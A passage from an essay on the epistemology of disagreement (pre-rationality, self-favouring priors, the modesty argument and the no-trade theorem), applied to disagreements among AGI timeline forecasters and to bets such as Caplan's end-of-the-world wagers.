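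Conditioning on how its prior arose does not necessarily fix the robot's problem, because the result depends on the prior itself. The robot gives heads a probability of 2/3, and it thinks the programmer's flip was equally likely to turn out as it did whether the next coin lands heads or tails. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the probability at 2/3. By its own standards, the robot has fully accounted for the origin of its prior and found it irrelevant.

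Demski describes a second robot that would do better. Cosmic rays occasionally hit its memory and alter its beliefs, and its builders allowed for this when they wrote its prior. Suppose one memory cell stores a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, but the prior gives a 30% chance if a ray has hit that cell. When the robot finds evidence of a hit, ordinary conditioning takes it to 30%. Unlike the first robot's prior, the second's already specified what to believe if its beliefs turned out to be accidental. Hanson's paper doesn't explain in general what a prior must be like for conditioning to have this effect, and Demski regards that as its main gap.

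People are probably somewhere between the two robots. In an example from Overcoming Bias, most would want to undo the change if a probe had randomly altered their beliefs a few minutes ago. Far fewer change their forecasts when they learn that optimism runs in families.

### Finding the common prior

Dai complained that Hanson had defined pre-rationality without giving a method for becoming pre-rational, and he suggested one. The robot that believes 2/3 can reason about the robot it would have been if the coin had landed the other way. The two are mirror images, so if one decides to switch to 1/2, the other will too. This is true of no other number, so 1/2 is the one the two possible robots can agree on.

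Real forecasters do not disagree symmetrically, as the robots do. Alice's 60% and Bob's 10% average to 35%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 29%. For the robots, both methods give 1/2. Symmetry determines a single compromise only when the disagreement is already symmetrical. Still, the difference between 29% and 35% is small compared with Alice and Bob's initial 50-point gap.

For inherited attitudes, by contrast, Hanson's paper suggests that a prior may depend on the average attitude of the species without violating pre-rationality. In the discussion of Demski's post, a sceptic asked why the average should be any better than one's own prior. Suppose that at birth everyone rolls a die for each proposition and takes a tenth of the roll as their prior, so that a three means 30%. The average prior is then 35% for everything, and the sceptic said that averaging rubbish produces rubbish.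 Another participant answered that averaging still removes the noise. The die scatters people's priors around 35% with a variance of about 0.03, so moving everyone to 35% reduces the expected squared error by that amount, whatever the true frequency is.

Averaging makes the group more accurate without giving anyone information about the proposition. People whose priors happened to be close to the truth become less accurate, but nobody knows who they are. Yudkowsky has objected that squared error may be the wrong way to measure mistakes. Averaging doesn't help under some other measures, though the participant who defended it thought those measures were unusual in practice.

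Hanson answered the complaint that he had offered no method by saying that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to ask for, and that he was trying to add one constraint to a slowly growing list. Demski compared the paper to John Nash's original proposal of the Nash equilibrium, since nobody expected Nash to explain how players would reach one. Game theorists have since found that players often can't, and Demski thinks a similar failure would eventually count against pre-rationality.

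Demski also questions pre-priors themselves, since no actual person has one. If a theorist constructs one for someone, it is unclear why that person should care that it conflicts with their prior. This doubt is serious for the full formalism, which requires a probability for every combination of priors and events, but the argument about forecasters requires much less. Lifland only has to ask himself whether AGI would have been any nearer if he and Kokotajlo had been born with each other's inclinations, and he can answer that without a pre-prior.

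Dai's other objection is that the argument proves too much. If we should reason as though we had learned which prior nature gave us, perhaps we should do the same with our values, and then everyone ought to want the same things. Hanson replied that values are about the person, but beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the person changes. Dai wasn't sure that this is the right place to draw the line between the objective and the subjective. For timelines, at least, it seems to be, because AGI will arrive in some year or not at all, whatever anyone wants.

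### No starting point outside every prior

Pre-rationality also has a problem with unreasonable priors, because the condition covers every prior that a person might have had. Suppose a doomsday sect might have raised Alice and left her with a prior that gave AGI by next year a 99% chance. To be pre-rational, her pre-agent must think AGI by next year is 99% likely in the worlds where the sect raised her. Taken literally, the condition therefore rules out the sensible view that the sect would have given her a mistaken prior.

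According to Demski, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, holds that every chain of justification ends somewhere, so no prior comes from an unbroken series of unbiased steps. Finding a bias in the process that made you is therefore not enough reason to give up your prior. In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky defends using induction to judge whether induction will keep working, since there is nothing better to judge it with. Similarly, a forecaster who doubts her prior has to examine it with a mind that the prior helped shape.

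This seems correct, and it means that Hanson cannot require anyone to reason from perfect neutrality. But it doesn't help most forecasters. Alice must reason with the beliefs she already has, including those about genetics, schools and the influence of colleagues. Those beliefs give her a reason to distrust the sect's prior, since sects pass on doctrines whether or not they are true. They don't give her that reason to distrust Bob, who has read the same papers and whose temperament was shaped by the same kinds of chance as hers. If she has seen something that he hasn't, that is information, and he should respond to it. Otherwise, she prefers her prior only because it is hers.

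A forecaster could come to prefer a different prior. In a later essay, *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski argues that the laws of probability don't require people to think their own priors are best. People can trust a friend's judgement, or a computer program that factors large numbers, over their own without knowing what answer either will give. He gives the example of a Bayesian who is sure that a fair coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. After 100 flips that difference is typically about eight, which leaves the Bayesian 256 to 1 in favour of one of the two false theories. As the flips continue, the favoured theory keeps changing.

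Correct conditioning will never lead this person to conclude that the coin is fair, because their prior rules that out. They would do better to notice the pattern and adopt a different prior. A forecaster who is sure that AI progress is either steady or accelerating could have the same problem, and a colleague whose prior allows for other possibilities might help her see it sooner.

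## Whether persistent disagreement is dishonest

A forecaster who prefers her own prior only because it is hers may still believe what she says, but Cowen and Hanson argue that most disagreements of this kind are dishonest. Because theorists disagree about which differences in priors are rational, Cowen and Hanson leave that question open and ask one they consider easier: whether people who disagree meet the standards of rationality that they apply to everyone else.

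Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because the people involved systematically break standards that they profess and hold others to. A disagreement can be dishonest in this sense without anyone lying. Most people in an argument feel that they believe most of what they say, and Cowen and Hanson doubt that so many could be mistaken about that. They think the root cause is that people want more from their beliefs than truth, and that self-deception usually keeps them from noticing.

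Their argument has five steps:

1. Truth-seeking people with a common prior do not knowingly disagree, and small doubts about each other allow only small disagreements.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time, and discussion rarely puts an end to it.
3. The best explanation is that accidents, such as a person's mood or the way a subject first came up, shape opinions, and that people then keep those opinions because of self-favouring priors. A self-favouring prior tells its owner, without any evidence, that he or she reasons better than others.
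4. When people criticise others, they condemn self-favouring beliefs.
5. People who disagree are therefore usually breaking a standard that they hold others to.

Cowen and Hanson present this as a working hypothesis. Aumann's theorem and its extensions support the first step, and everyday experience supports the second. The claims about what people's priors favour and what people condemn are psychological, and there is less evidence for them.

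### John, Mary and the car

In Cowen and Hanson's main example, John and Mary hear a noise, look out of nearby windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary takes John to be an honest truth-seeker who would believe what she believes given the same information, his impression is evidence about the car, and she has no reason to give hers more weight just because it is hers. If she has perfect eyesight and he is short-sighted, she can trust her own impression more, but then he should trust hers more too. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they can also pool what they know about that, such as who wears glasses.

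Suppose John's impression was of a six-year-old car and Mary's of a three-year-old one. Exactly one of them is right, and they have no evidence about which. Each has a self-favouring prior that gives their own impression an 80% chance of being right. John's estimate is therefore 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 years, and Mary's is 3.6. They know each other's estimates and how each arrived at them, and they can go on talking without getting any closer. If Alice and Bob weight their forecasts of 60% and 10% for AGI by 2030 in the same way, Alice moves to 50% and Bob to 20%, which leaves them 30 points apart.

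A person could plausibly be born with a self-favouring prior, though not with a detailed set of opinions, because DNA could carry the single belief that one reasons better than other people. Combined with accidental first impressions, that belief could produce many disagreements.

John may know all this about himself. He may accept that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better judge, and Mary may accept the same with the names reversed. They then agree about what each of them believes, but they still have different priors. Cowen and Hanson object that such priors violate indexical independence, a condition Hanson proposed in an unpublished paper. An indexical is a word like "I", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Let F be a full description of John and Mary that does not use the word "I", covering their eyesight, education, experience and so on. The condition requires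 that:

P(John is the better judge | F, I am John) = P(John is the better judge | F, I am Mary)

In the example, John's prior puts 80% on the left and 20% on the right. Learning who "I" refers to can be informative. Someone with amnesia who remembers only that he is very clever learns something about John when he discovers that he is John. But a prior contains no such memories, so this exception does not apply. Pre-rationality is a condition on how people came to have their priors, whereas indexical independence requires only that a prior not favour whoever holds it.

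A forecaster can satisfy the condition and still give some people's opinions more weight. For example, she might believe people who have trained large models forecast AI progress better. That belief may be true or false, but it applies to anyone who has trained large models. By contrast, any forecaster could claim, without support, to be better at forecasting AI progress.

### What people condemn

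Most people have never thought about priors, so Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from what they complain about in others. People object when someone contradicts himself or ignores relevant evidence, and perhaps even more often when someone's beliefs flatter him. Examples include a school administrator who favours his son for an award, a judge who keeps a case in which he has an interest, and a manager who trusts his own judgement on an engineering decision over that of subordinates who seem better qualified.

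These examples do not quite show that people condemn self-favouring priors. The judge and the administrator have something to gain from the decision, which is evidence of bias, and the manager is ignoring evidence that his subordinates know more than he does. In a cleaner example, two equally qualified people with no stake in the answer would each trust their own opinion a little more than the other's, and few people would condemn them for it. Cowen and Hanson themselves observe that people often attach more shame to agreeing too easily, and many academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest.

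In a 2015 comment on a short Econlib post about the paper, a reader makes a similar point about politicians. People think badly of a politician whose views shift towards those of whoever spoke to him last, even though under the theory people would also respond to the opinions they hear. The comparison is imperfect because a Bayesian would not care who spoke last.

Cowen and Hanson could reply that people praise conviction as a trait of character, not as a sign of accuracy. Someone who admires Mary for sticking to her opinion doesn't think her determination makes her right about the car. This reply seems correct, and it means that people do hold the standard the argument requires, at least when they want to know whom to believe. But a person who also values conviction is trying to meet two conflicting standards, which is more forgivable than breaking their only standard.

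Cowen and Hanson also accept that people who consider self-favouring priors rational, and stop criticising others for having them, can disagree without breaking a standard they profess. Another reader of Econlib asked whether the paper should therefore have concluded only that most people have different priors. A third replied that today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so if everyone began life with the same prior, some earlier disagreement must have been dishonest. That doesn't follow, because two people who had seen different things and hadn't yet spoken could honestly have had different posteriors.

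AGI forecasters can use this defense, but only in limited cases. A forecaster who attributes a colleague's late date only to a different prior is not dishonest in this sense. One who dismisses the late date as complacency, or an early one as hype, is holding someone else's beliefs to a standard that the forecaster should also meet.

### Trusting oneself for a reason

Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Most of those sociologists must have been wrong. The professors could have been right, because a few terrible colleagues could pull the average down, and because good teachers may think the job is mainly teaching while good researchers think it is mainly research. Neither survey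 measured how people weigh one another's opinions. Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment is more relevant. Its subjects gave their own information more than twice the weight they gave other people's, although a small group of subjects accounted for most of the effect.

People sometimes have good evidence for trusting their own judgement. For forecasters, this would usually be a record on questions that have resolved, but the record has to be fairly long. Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of them is the better forecaster and is right on 60% of the questions where they take opposite sides, but at first they have no idea which of them it is. Each such question Alice gets right multiplies the odds that she is the better forecaster by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each one Bob gets right divides them by 1.5. To be 80% sure that she is the better forecaster, Alice must be four questions ahead. The better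 forecaster's lead grows by an average of only one question in every five, so reaching four would typically take about twenty questions. Probably few AGI forecasters have a record like that against one another, but if Alice did, Bob should move towards her view.

Evidence can also show that the other person is not seeking the truth. The Econlib post gives the example of Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*, who reflects that his interrogator O'Brien has already examined and rejected every idea he has ever had, and concludes that he, not O'Brien, must be mad. The post praises him for reasoning this way at all, but notes that the theorem applies only if O'Brien is also an honest truth-seeker, and that his use of torture is evidence against his credibility. Similarly, an AGI forecaster who has an answer to every objection deserves deference only if good objections would have changed his mind.

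### Counting the people who agree

Cowen and Hanson call people meta-rational if they are honest truth-seekers who meet the standards most people uphold and form opinions as though they understood the theory of disagreement. Two meta-rational people who recognised each other as such might still differ about values, but they would have no disagreements that came from each thinking himself the better judge. They should be able to recognise each other in a long enough conversation, because neither could predict which way the other's next opinion would differ from his own last one. If many people were meta-rational, many pairs should therefore have stopped disagreeing in this way.

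The number of pairs is easy to estimate. Suppose there are N people, a fraction f of them are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with others chosen at random. Each conversation involves two people, so there are CN/2 conversations. Both people are meta-rational in a fraction f² of them, so the expected number of agreeing pairs is f²CN/2. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one meta-rational person in 10,000, this comes to:

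(1/10,000)² × 100 × 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 pairs

If two million academics each have a thousand such conversations, the same fraction gives ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson say there should be far more pairs if meta-rational people had other ways of recognising one another and preferred one another's company. They know of no such pairs, except perhaps in cult-like or fan-like relationships, which have a more obvious explanation. They conclude that meta-rational people are either extremely rare or unable to recognise one another.

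Because the formula squares f, the number of pairs falls much faster than the number of meta-rational people as f decreases. These are the worldwide figures for other values of f.

| Meta-rational people | Number in the world | Expected agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |

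There could thus be two thousand meta-rational people in the world, with probably no two of them ever having had a long conversation.

Cowen and Hanson know of no agreeing pairs, but this is weak evidence for the lower rows. A thousand pairs contain at most 2,000 people, or one person in a million, and the ten academic pairs contain at most twenty, or one academic in 100,000. If Cowen and Hanson knew a thousand academics well between them, they would have had only about a 1% chance of knowing a member of one of those ten pairs, and they would also have had to notice that the pair never disagreed. Their experience is better evidence against larger fractions. If one academic in a hundred were meta-rational, they would know about ten such people, each with about ten agreeing partners, and would surely have noticed.

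Even if one person in a hundred is free of self-favouring priors, a forecaster needs strong evidence to think she is one of them. Feeling fair-minded is not strong evidence, since nearly everyone feels that way. Cowen and Hanson apply this to themselves and conclude that nobody has much reason to be confident in their own meta-rationality.

### The authors' own disagreements

Cowen and Hanson's argument is about most people, and they don't exempt themselves. They report that academics who accept that disagreement is irrational go on disagreeing, even with each other. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson credits Hanson's website with inspiring his work on the subject and calls his own failure to agree with everything Hanson says "an extremely puzzling fact".

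Their conclusion may also be a minority opinion, since most people think their own disagreements are honest. Someone who followed the advice to move towards other people's views might therefore have to move away from that conclusion. Cowen and Hanson say in a footnote that a model of self-deception should ideally select itself as the best model when applied to disputes about self-deception, and that this is harder if most people deny that they deceive themselves.

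An argument can be correct even if its authors do not live up to it, but their failure is relevant to why people keep disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson think people could stop with relatively little effort. They infer that most people accept not being truth-seekers, since even those who know the theory keep disagreeing. Self-confidence has other rewards. Salesmen sell more when they believe in the product, and unreasonably optimistic scientists may work harder. A forecaster who vigorously defends an unusual date probably also attracts more readers than one who repeats the median.

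Another possibility is that people who know the theory keep disagreeing because they do not know what to do instead. Nobody can agree with everyone when the others disagree with each other. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that there are many ways to define a middle opinion, that people can disagree about which is best, and that they have no general recipe. Kokotajlo and Lifland could easily choose a date halfway between theirs, but a forecaster who wants to agree with the AI Futures Project, the 2026 expert panel and every other published forecast would first have to decide how much weight to give each.

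### Whether "dishonest" is the right word

Dishonesty ordinarily involves an intent to mislead, but Cowen and Hanson use the word without that meaning. They also use "honest" in more than one sense. Early in the paper, they say that people consider their disagreements honest when they respect each other's abilities and take each other's stated opinions as sincere best estimates. Alice and Bob could fully meet that condition and still be dishonest in the paper's main sense, because each has a self-favouring prior and criticises such priors in others.

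Failing to allow for one's own errors is a fault, but it isn't always dishonest. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, observes that people have incomplete evidence and respond to it imperfectly, and says that part of being rational is taking account of both. A person who has never thought about how often people like her are wrong is less rational than she could be, but she hasn't deceived anyone else, and perhaps not herself either. Cowen and Hanson also use "hypocritical", which is closer to what they mean, and "inconsistent" is closer still for people who have never noticed the conflict.

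The word "dishonest" matters because listeners should respond differently to lying and to self-favouring beliefs. If Bob thinks Alice would say 60% whatever she believed, he learns nothing about AGI from her number. If he thinks only that she trusts herself too much, her 60% still reflects what she has learned, and he should adjust it and use it. Someone who hears that AGI forecasters are dishonest, and takes the word in its usual sense, might discard evidence that the argument gives no reason to ignore.

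### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both knew the agreement theorem and had argued at length about what it means for human beings, and then they disagreed for years about AI. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, their main debate took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They discussed whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it would suddenly surpass everything else (a "hard takeoff", or "FOOM"), whether anyone needed a theory of how to make such an AI friendly, and the prospects for running copies of human brains on computers. They debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014. They argued more about how AI would develop than about when, but the evidence was as indirect as it is for dates.

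Yudkowsky had already explained in *The Modesty Argument* why the theorem did not persuade him to defer. The title is his name for the view that two people who still disagree after sharing their reasons should each move towards the other until they agree. His main objection is that Bayesians agree because each of them tries to be accurate, not because they try to agree. Accurate maps of a city will be consistent with one another, but someone sitting at home with the curtains drawn could invent five consistent maps that look nothing like the city. In the same way, people who copy the Bayesians' agreement but not their method may end up consistent and wrong.

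Supporters of modesty can reply that averaging makes a group more accurate. If Alice and Bob both move to 35%, the average of their squared errors falls by 0.0625 whether or not AGI arrives by 2030. But if Alice calculates her expected squared error using her own 60%, moving to 35% raises it by the same amount. Yudkowsky thinks that accepting the average can be generous to the group without being rational for the individual. The averaging argument gives Alice a reason to move only if she already doubts that her 60% is better than Bob's 10%, and whether she should doubt it is the original question.

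Yudkowsky also describes cases in which he thinks one side plainly should not change its view. A dreaming person may be convinced that he is awake, but that is no reason for a person who is awake to doubt it. In a recorded call, a customer of the phone company Verizon tried to explain the difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents to five levels of customer support, and nobody understood. The floor manager told him that everyone he had spoken to had confirmed the charge. Yudkowsky doesn't think the customer should have doubted his arithmetic. Yudkowsky prefers to judge each case for himself, even at the risk of favouring himself, and admits that he cannot fully explain how the Modesty Argument goes wrong.

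In the comments, Hanson asked how people can tell that they are in one of these cases. He said that feeling the other side is obviously wrong is a very unreliable sign, since people are far too quick to feel it. He thought people should use this explanation less often than they are inclined to until they find a reason to think they make the mistake less than others do. He also answered the complaint that he had offered no exact procedure. If someone says an event has a 30% chance of happening and a 90% chance of not happening, he argued, it is fair to object that the numbers should add up to 100%, even without knowing the correct ones.

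Another commenter supplied the kind of reason Hanson was asking for. The Verizon customer could know that he was unusually good at arithmetic, that the representatives were all reading from the same screen and so were not independent witnesses, and that admitting the mistake might force the company to cut many other bills. None of these reasons depends on who is speaking. The commenter also pointed out that people can know they are sincere without being able to prove it to anyone else. This helps an AI company employee whom outsiders suspect of hype, but only against the charge of lying, because self-deceived people also feel sincere.

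In *True Sources of Disagreement*, published on 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky guessed at why he and Hanson disagreed about AI. He thought Hanson was treating future AIs as black boxes that resembled people but were cheaper to make, while Yudkowsky wanted to look inside and ask what would happen if someone enlarged, sped up or redesigned the mind. Hanson said he distrusted abstractions that experience had not vetted. Yudkowsky judged that experience supported a simple growth model of his own at least as well as one Hanson had published, so he suspected Hanson had some other objection. He also wrote that each of them might suspect the other of emotional motives, and said he could not make himself believe in the future Hanson described.

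This exchange does not show that either Hanson or Yudkowsky relied on a self-favouring prior. A rule against untested abstractions applies equally to both, and Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had not applied it evenly to his own model. Self-deception could explain uneven application, but so could an honest disagreement about which models resemble things economists have seen before. The exchange does show that disagreement can persist between people who know the theorem.

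Yudkowsky later developed his case into a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, which opposes what he calls modest epistemology, deferring by default to the average or expert opinion. It argues in part that experts can leave a known error in place when nobody who could correct it would gain by doing so, and that an outsider who understands their incentives can sometimes tell where this has happened. Rereading the book led Hanson to take what he called a mixed intermediate position in *On Disagreement, Again*.

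He still thinks that two similarly able people who reach different conclusions should usually expect to end up somewhere in between. But he finds some of the counterexamples persuasive. One is a rock painted with the claim that it is listening carefully. When his wife wakes him to say he is snoring, he often denies it, half asleep, and he concedes that she can comfortably disagree with him. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that the personal experiences most believers cite are not strong enough evidence for a God who intervenes in their lives. He suggests that social rewards for faith have stopped them from reasoning about this subject.

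*On Disagreement, Again* allows people with the same expertise as everyone else to reject a consensus only if they can identify a strong way the subject breaks most people's thinking. A few weak clues or a general suspicion that other people's minds have broken in some as yet unnoticed way are not enough. Hanson is more lenient towards specialists who lack credentials and whose discoveries would not have brought anyone quick rewards, as long as they test their views hard.

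People on both sides of the AGI timelines debate can name such a mechanism. Those who forecast early dates can say that "AGI in three years" sounds absurd, so respectable people avoid saying it. Those who forecast late dates can say that early dates attract money and attention to the people who announce them. Both effects are probably real, but neither seems as strong as the effect of being asleep. By Hanson's later standard, a forecaster could use either to justify a modest departure from the consensus but not a gap of two decades.

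### Swapping the roles

Indexical independence suggests a test. A forecaster writes down why she gives someone else's date less weight than her own, then imagines that person giving the same reason for discounting hers. If she would reject the reason coming from them, either she is relying on a prior that favours herself or she has left out part of her real reason.

Yudkowsky lists three common excuses for persistent disagreement: the other person makes plainly flawed arguments, has not taken opposing arguments into account, or trusts their own judgment too much. He warns that creationists use all three against scientists, and suggests that people should be less confident that the other person has these faults if outside observers cannot see them. The excuses can be true, but they don't support either side when both sides offer them.

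In 2026, a forecaster who gave AI research a 50% chance of being fully automated within five years wrote that deferring to other experts would not lengthen those timelines by much. The forecaster argued that deferring would also raise the chance of very early automation, that publishing a mostly independent view helps prevent a cascade in which everybody defers to everybody else, and that the arguments for short timelines were good, though hard to set out.

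The worry about cascades still holds when the positions are swapped. An expert whose median is 2050 could raise it too, and readers would benefit if both published independent views. But this justifies publishing an independent view, not believing it or acting on it. The claim that deference changes little holds up less well. If the expert with the 2050 median also made it, neither would move, and at least one would be giving the other too little weight, provided they meant the same event. Arguments that are hard to put into words have the same problem. The early forecaster may well have some, but so may the late one, and each person's number is evidence of arguments the other has not heard.

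Another response to expert disagreement in 2026 has been to recommend broad timelines. The argument is that anyone with a narrow distribution must think equally well-informed people are unlikely to see the matter more clearly, even though an equal would do so half the time. The recommendation easily passes the test, since it applies equally to everyone, whatever date they favour. But two people can both spread their probability over fifty years and still disagree, with one giving AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and the other 10%. To agree, they would also have to settle how much weight each distribution should get.

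Arguments about AI itself usually pass the test easily. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* traces the 20-year gap between Erdil's and Barnett's forecasts to how each reads AI's uneven progress, and in particular to whether the ability to act as an agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Erdil's reason would be just as good if Barnett had thought of it. Lifland, by contrast, guessed that the largest difference between him and Kokotajlo outside their model was a matter of "vibes". An intuition about how long progress will take would fail the test as a reason for either man to discount the other. But Lifland offered it to describe the gap, and a forecaster who admits to an intuition and does not fault other people for theirs has not broken any standard that Cowen and Hanson describe.

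In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did in 2022, but slightly sooner than experts did in 2026. Someone who discounted superforecasters in 2022 because they knew too little about AI should still discount them, even if their new dates are more welcome, and someone who preferred them for their tournament record should accept their earlier dates now. Superforecasters may have learned a lot about AI in those four years, which would be a fair reason to trust them more, but people on both sides should then take it into account. A commentator who has changed which group to trust without such a reason has probably been choosing the group whose dates they prefer.

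People often trust their own judgement because they do well on tests of intelligence, rationality or knowledge that they happen to favour. In his later post, Hanson also asks whether they reliably defer to others who pass more of those tests. A machine learning researcher who dismisses superforecasters for never having trained a model could ask whether she defers to colleagues who have trained more models than she has and expect AGI twenty years later than she does. If she doesn't, her trust in her own date doesn't come from her experience in training models.

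A forecaster can still cheat by defining the relevant expertise so narrowly that only she and her friends have it. Cowen and Hanson list possible signs of self-deception, including self-interest, emotional arousal and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. They similarly warn that self-deceivers could emphasise whichever signs favour them in each dispute. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the criteria first, writing down who best meets them, and only then looking up those people's predicted dates for AGI.

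## What bets on AGI dates reveal

A forecaster can choose her criteria for expertise before she looks at anyone's dates, but nobody else can check that she did. A public bet is easier to check. If Alice thinks Bob is badly wrong about AGI, she can offer him a bet, and if she never does, people may wonder whether she believes her own number. But economists have shown that rational people with a common prior and nothing to insure against shouldn't make such bets with each other.

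### The no-trade theorem

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) imagine a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop and wonders whether to speculate on it. They assume the traders start from a Pareto-optimal position, in which no further deal could help one without hurting another. They prove that private information then gives the traders no reason to trade, provided any trade is common knowledge and acceptable to all of them.

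The proof for a bet on AGI is Aumann's averaging argument with money in place of probabilities. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice wants to bet on AGI by 2035 and Bob wants to bet against it. Let M be the set of states that common knowledge leaves open. Alice expects to gain in each of her cells within M, so under the prior she gains on average across M. Bob does too, for the same reason. But whatever one wins the other loses, so the two averages cannot both be positive.

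Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with an example that works equally well for AGI. A research programme will produce one of five findings, and Alice and Bob share this prior.

| Finding | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Alice learns whether the finding is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. They consider an even one-dollar bet, with Alice betting on AGI. The finding is 3. Alice gives AGI a 2/3 chance and Bob gives it 1/3, so both want to bet. Each then considers what the other's acceptance implies.

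1. If the finding were 1, Bob would know it, see that AGI was 80% likely, and refuse.
2. So if Alice has learned that the finding is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, where AGI has only a 25% chance. She should refuse in both cases.
3. Likewise, Alice would refuse if the finding were 5. If Bob has learned that it is 4 or 5 and she accepts, it must be 4, where AGI has a 75% chance, so he should refuse in both cases.
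4. Alice now accepts only on 3 or 4, and Bob only on 2 or 3. The bet goes ahead only on 3, where AGI has an even chance and neither expects to gain.

If they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet at all. One step of this reasoning wouldn't stop them. If Alice asks only whether Bob would want the bet based on his own evidence, she finds that he would on both 3 and 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who wouldn't join a club that would have him as a member.

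So when two people bet, one of the conditions has failed. They may have different priors, one of them may enjoy gambling or have reasoned badly, or the bet may insure one of them against something. People trade heavily in real markets, and Milgrom and Stokey ended by asking why traders gather information they cannot profit from. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes the passage.

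The no-trade theorem doesn't need a fully common prior. It is enough that the traders agree on how likely each piece of evidence is if AGI is coming and if it isn't. They may start with different odds on AGI itself, but a Pareto-optimal starting position already includes every bet those odds would lead them to make. AGI forecasters have had few chances to make such bets, so a first bet between two of them may show only that they started with different odds. They may still read new evidence in the same way.

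### What a dollar is worth after AGI

Bets on AGI are harder to interpret than bets on grain because AGI may change what the winnings are worth. Suppose a woman gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and thinks that a dollar would then be worth a fifth of what it would be worth to her otherwise. She stakes $1 to win W dollars. She breaks even when

0.5 × W × 1/5 = 0.5 × 1

so W is 5, and she needs odds of 5 to 1. In general, someone who gives AGI probability p and values a dollar after AGI at v times its value otherwise needs W = (1 − p) ÷ (p × v). An onlooker who ignores v will misread her odds.

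| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives | Odds she needs | Probability an onlooker would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None are enough | 0% |
| One fifth | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| The same | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Double | 1 to 2 | 67% |

Her probability is 50% in every row. A dollar after AGI might be worth less to her if everyone is rich, nothing if everyone is dead, or more if she loses her job to AI and lives on her savings. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that extra spending tends to matter less as people get richer, and that new goods have historically weakened this tendency without reversing it. That points to the lower values, at least for people who share in the growth.

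People can bet on AGI even when they agree about its probability. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by a given date, but a dollar after AGI is worth its full value to Alice and a fifth of that to Bob. If Alice bets $1 that it will arrive against Bob's $2 that it won't, she expects to gain 50 cents and he expects to gain the equivalent of 30 cents. Bob gains by moving money to the outcome where it is worth more to him, and Alice gains from the favorable odds. Their bet is consistent with the theorem because they did not start from a Pareto-optimal position.

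### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is to pay the pessimist up front. The economist Caplan (2026) describes how this works in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The optimist hands over money now, and the pessimist can spend it while there is still time. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back more.

Caplan made his first bet of this kind with Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan also wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

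Paying Yudkowsky up front avoids the problem that money may be worthless after a catastrophe, but it makes the bet depend on interest rates. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles over the 13 years. Suppose Yudkowsky discounted later money at 2% a year after inflation, so that he valued $100 in 2017 as much as $129 in 2030 if he was still alive. Caplan's offer then made sense for him only if he saw at least a 35% chance of never having to repay. At a discount rate of 4%, a 17% chance was enough. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. If Yudkowsky could borrow elsewhere at less than 5.5% above inflation, the other loan was the better deal whatever he believed about AI.

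Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer a strong belief from the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky was jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning record to keep the world in existence. The bet also concerns the end of the world, so someone who expected AGI in 2028 and thought humans would survive it should have taken Caplan's side.

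In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted the same terms. Caplan put up $250, and Colbourn owes him $500 in 2030 if the world has not ended, so the money now doubles in less than four years. Someone who discounts later money at 10% a year after inflation should want this deal only if they put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 27% or more. The bet is stronger evidence of belief than the 2017 one, but the belief is still about extinction rather than the date of AGI.

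### Bets on milestones

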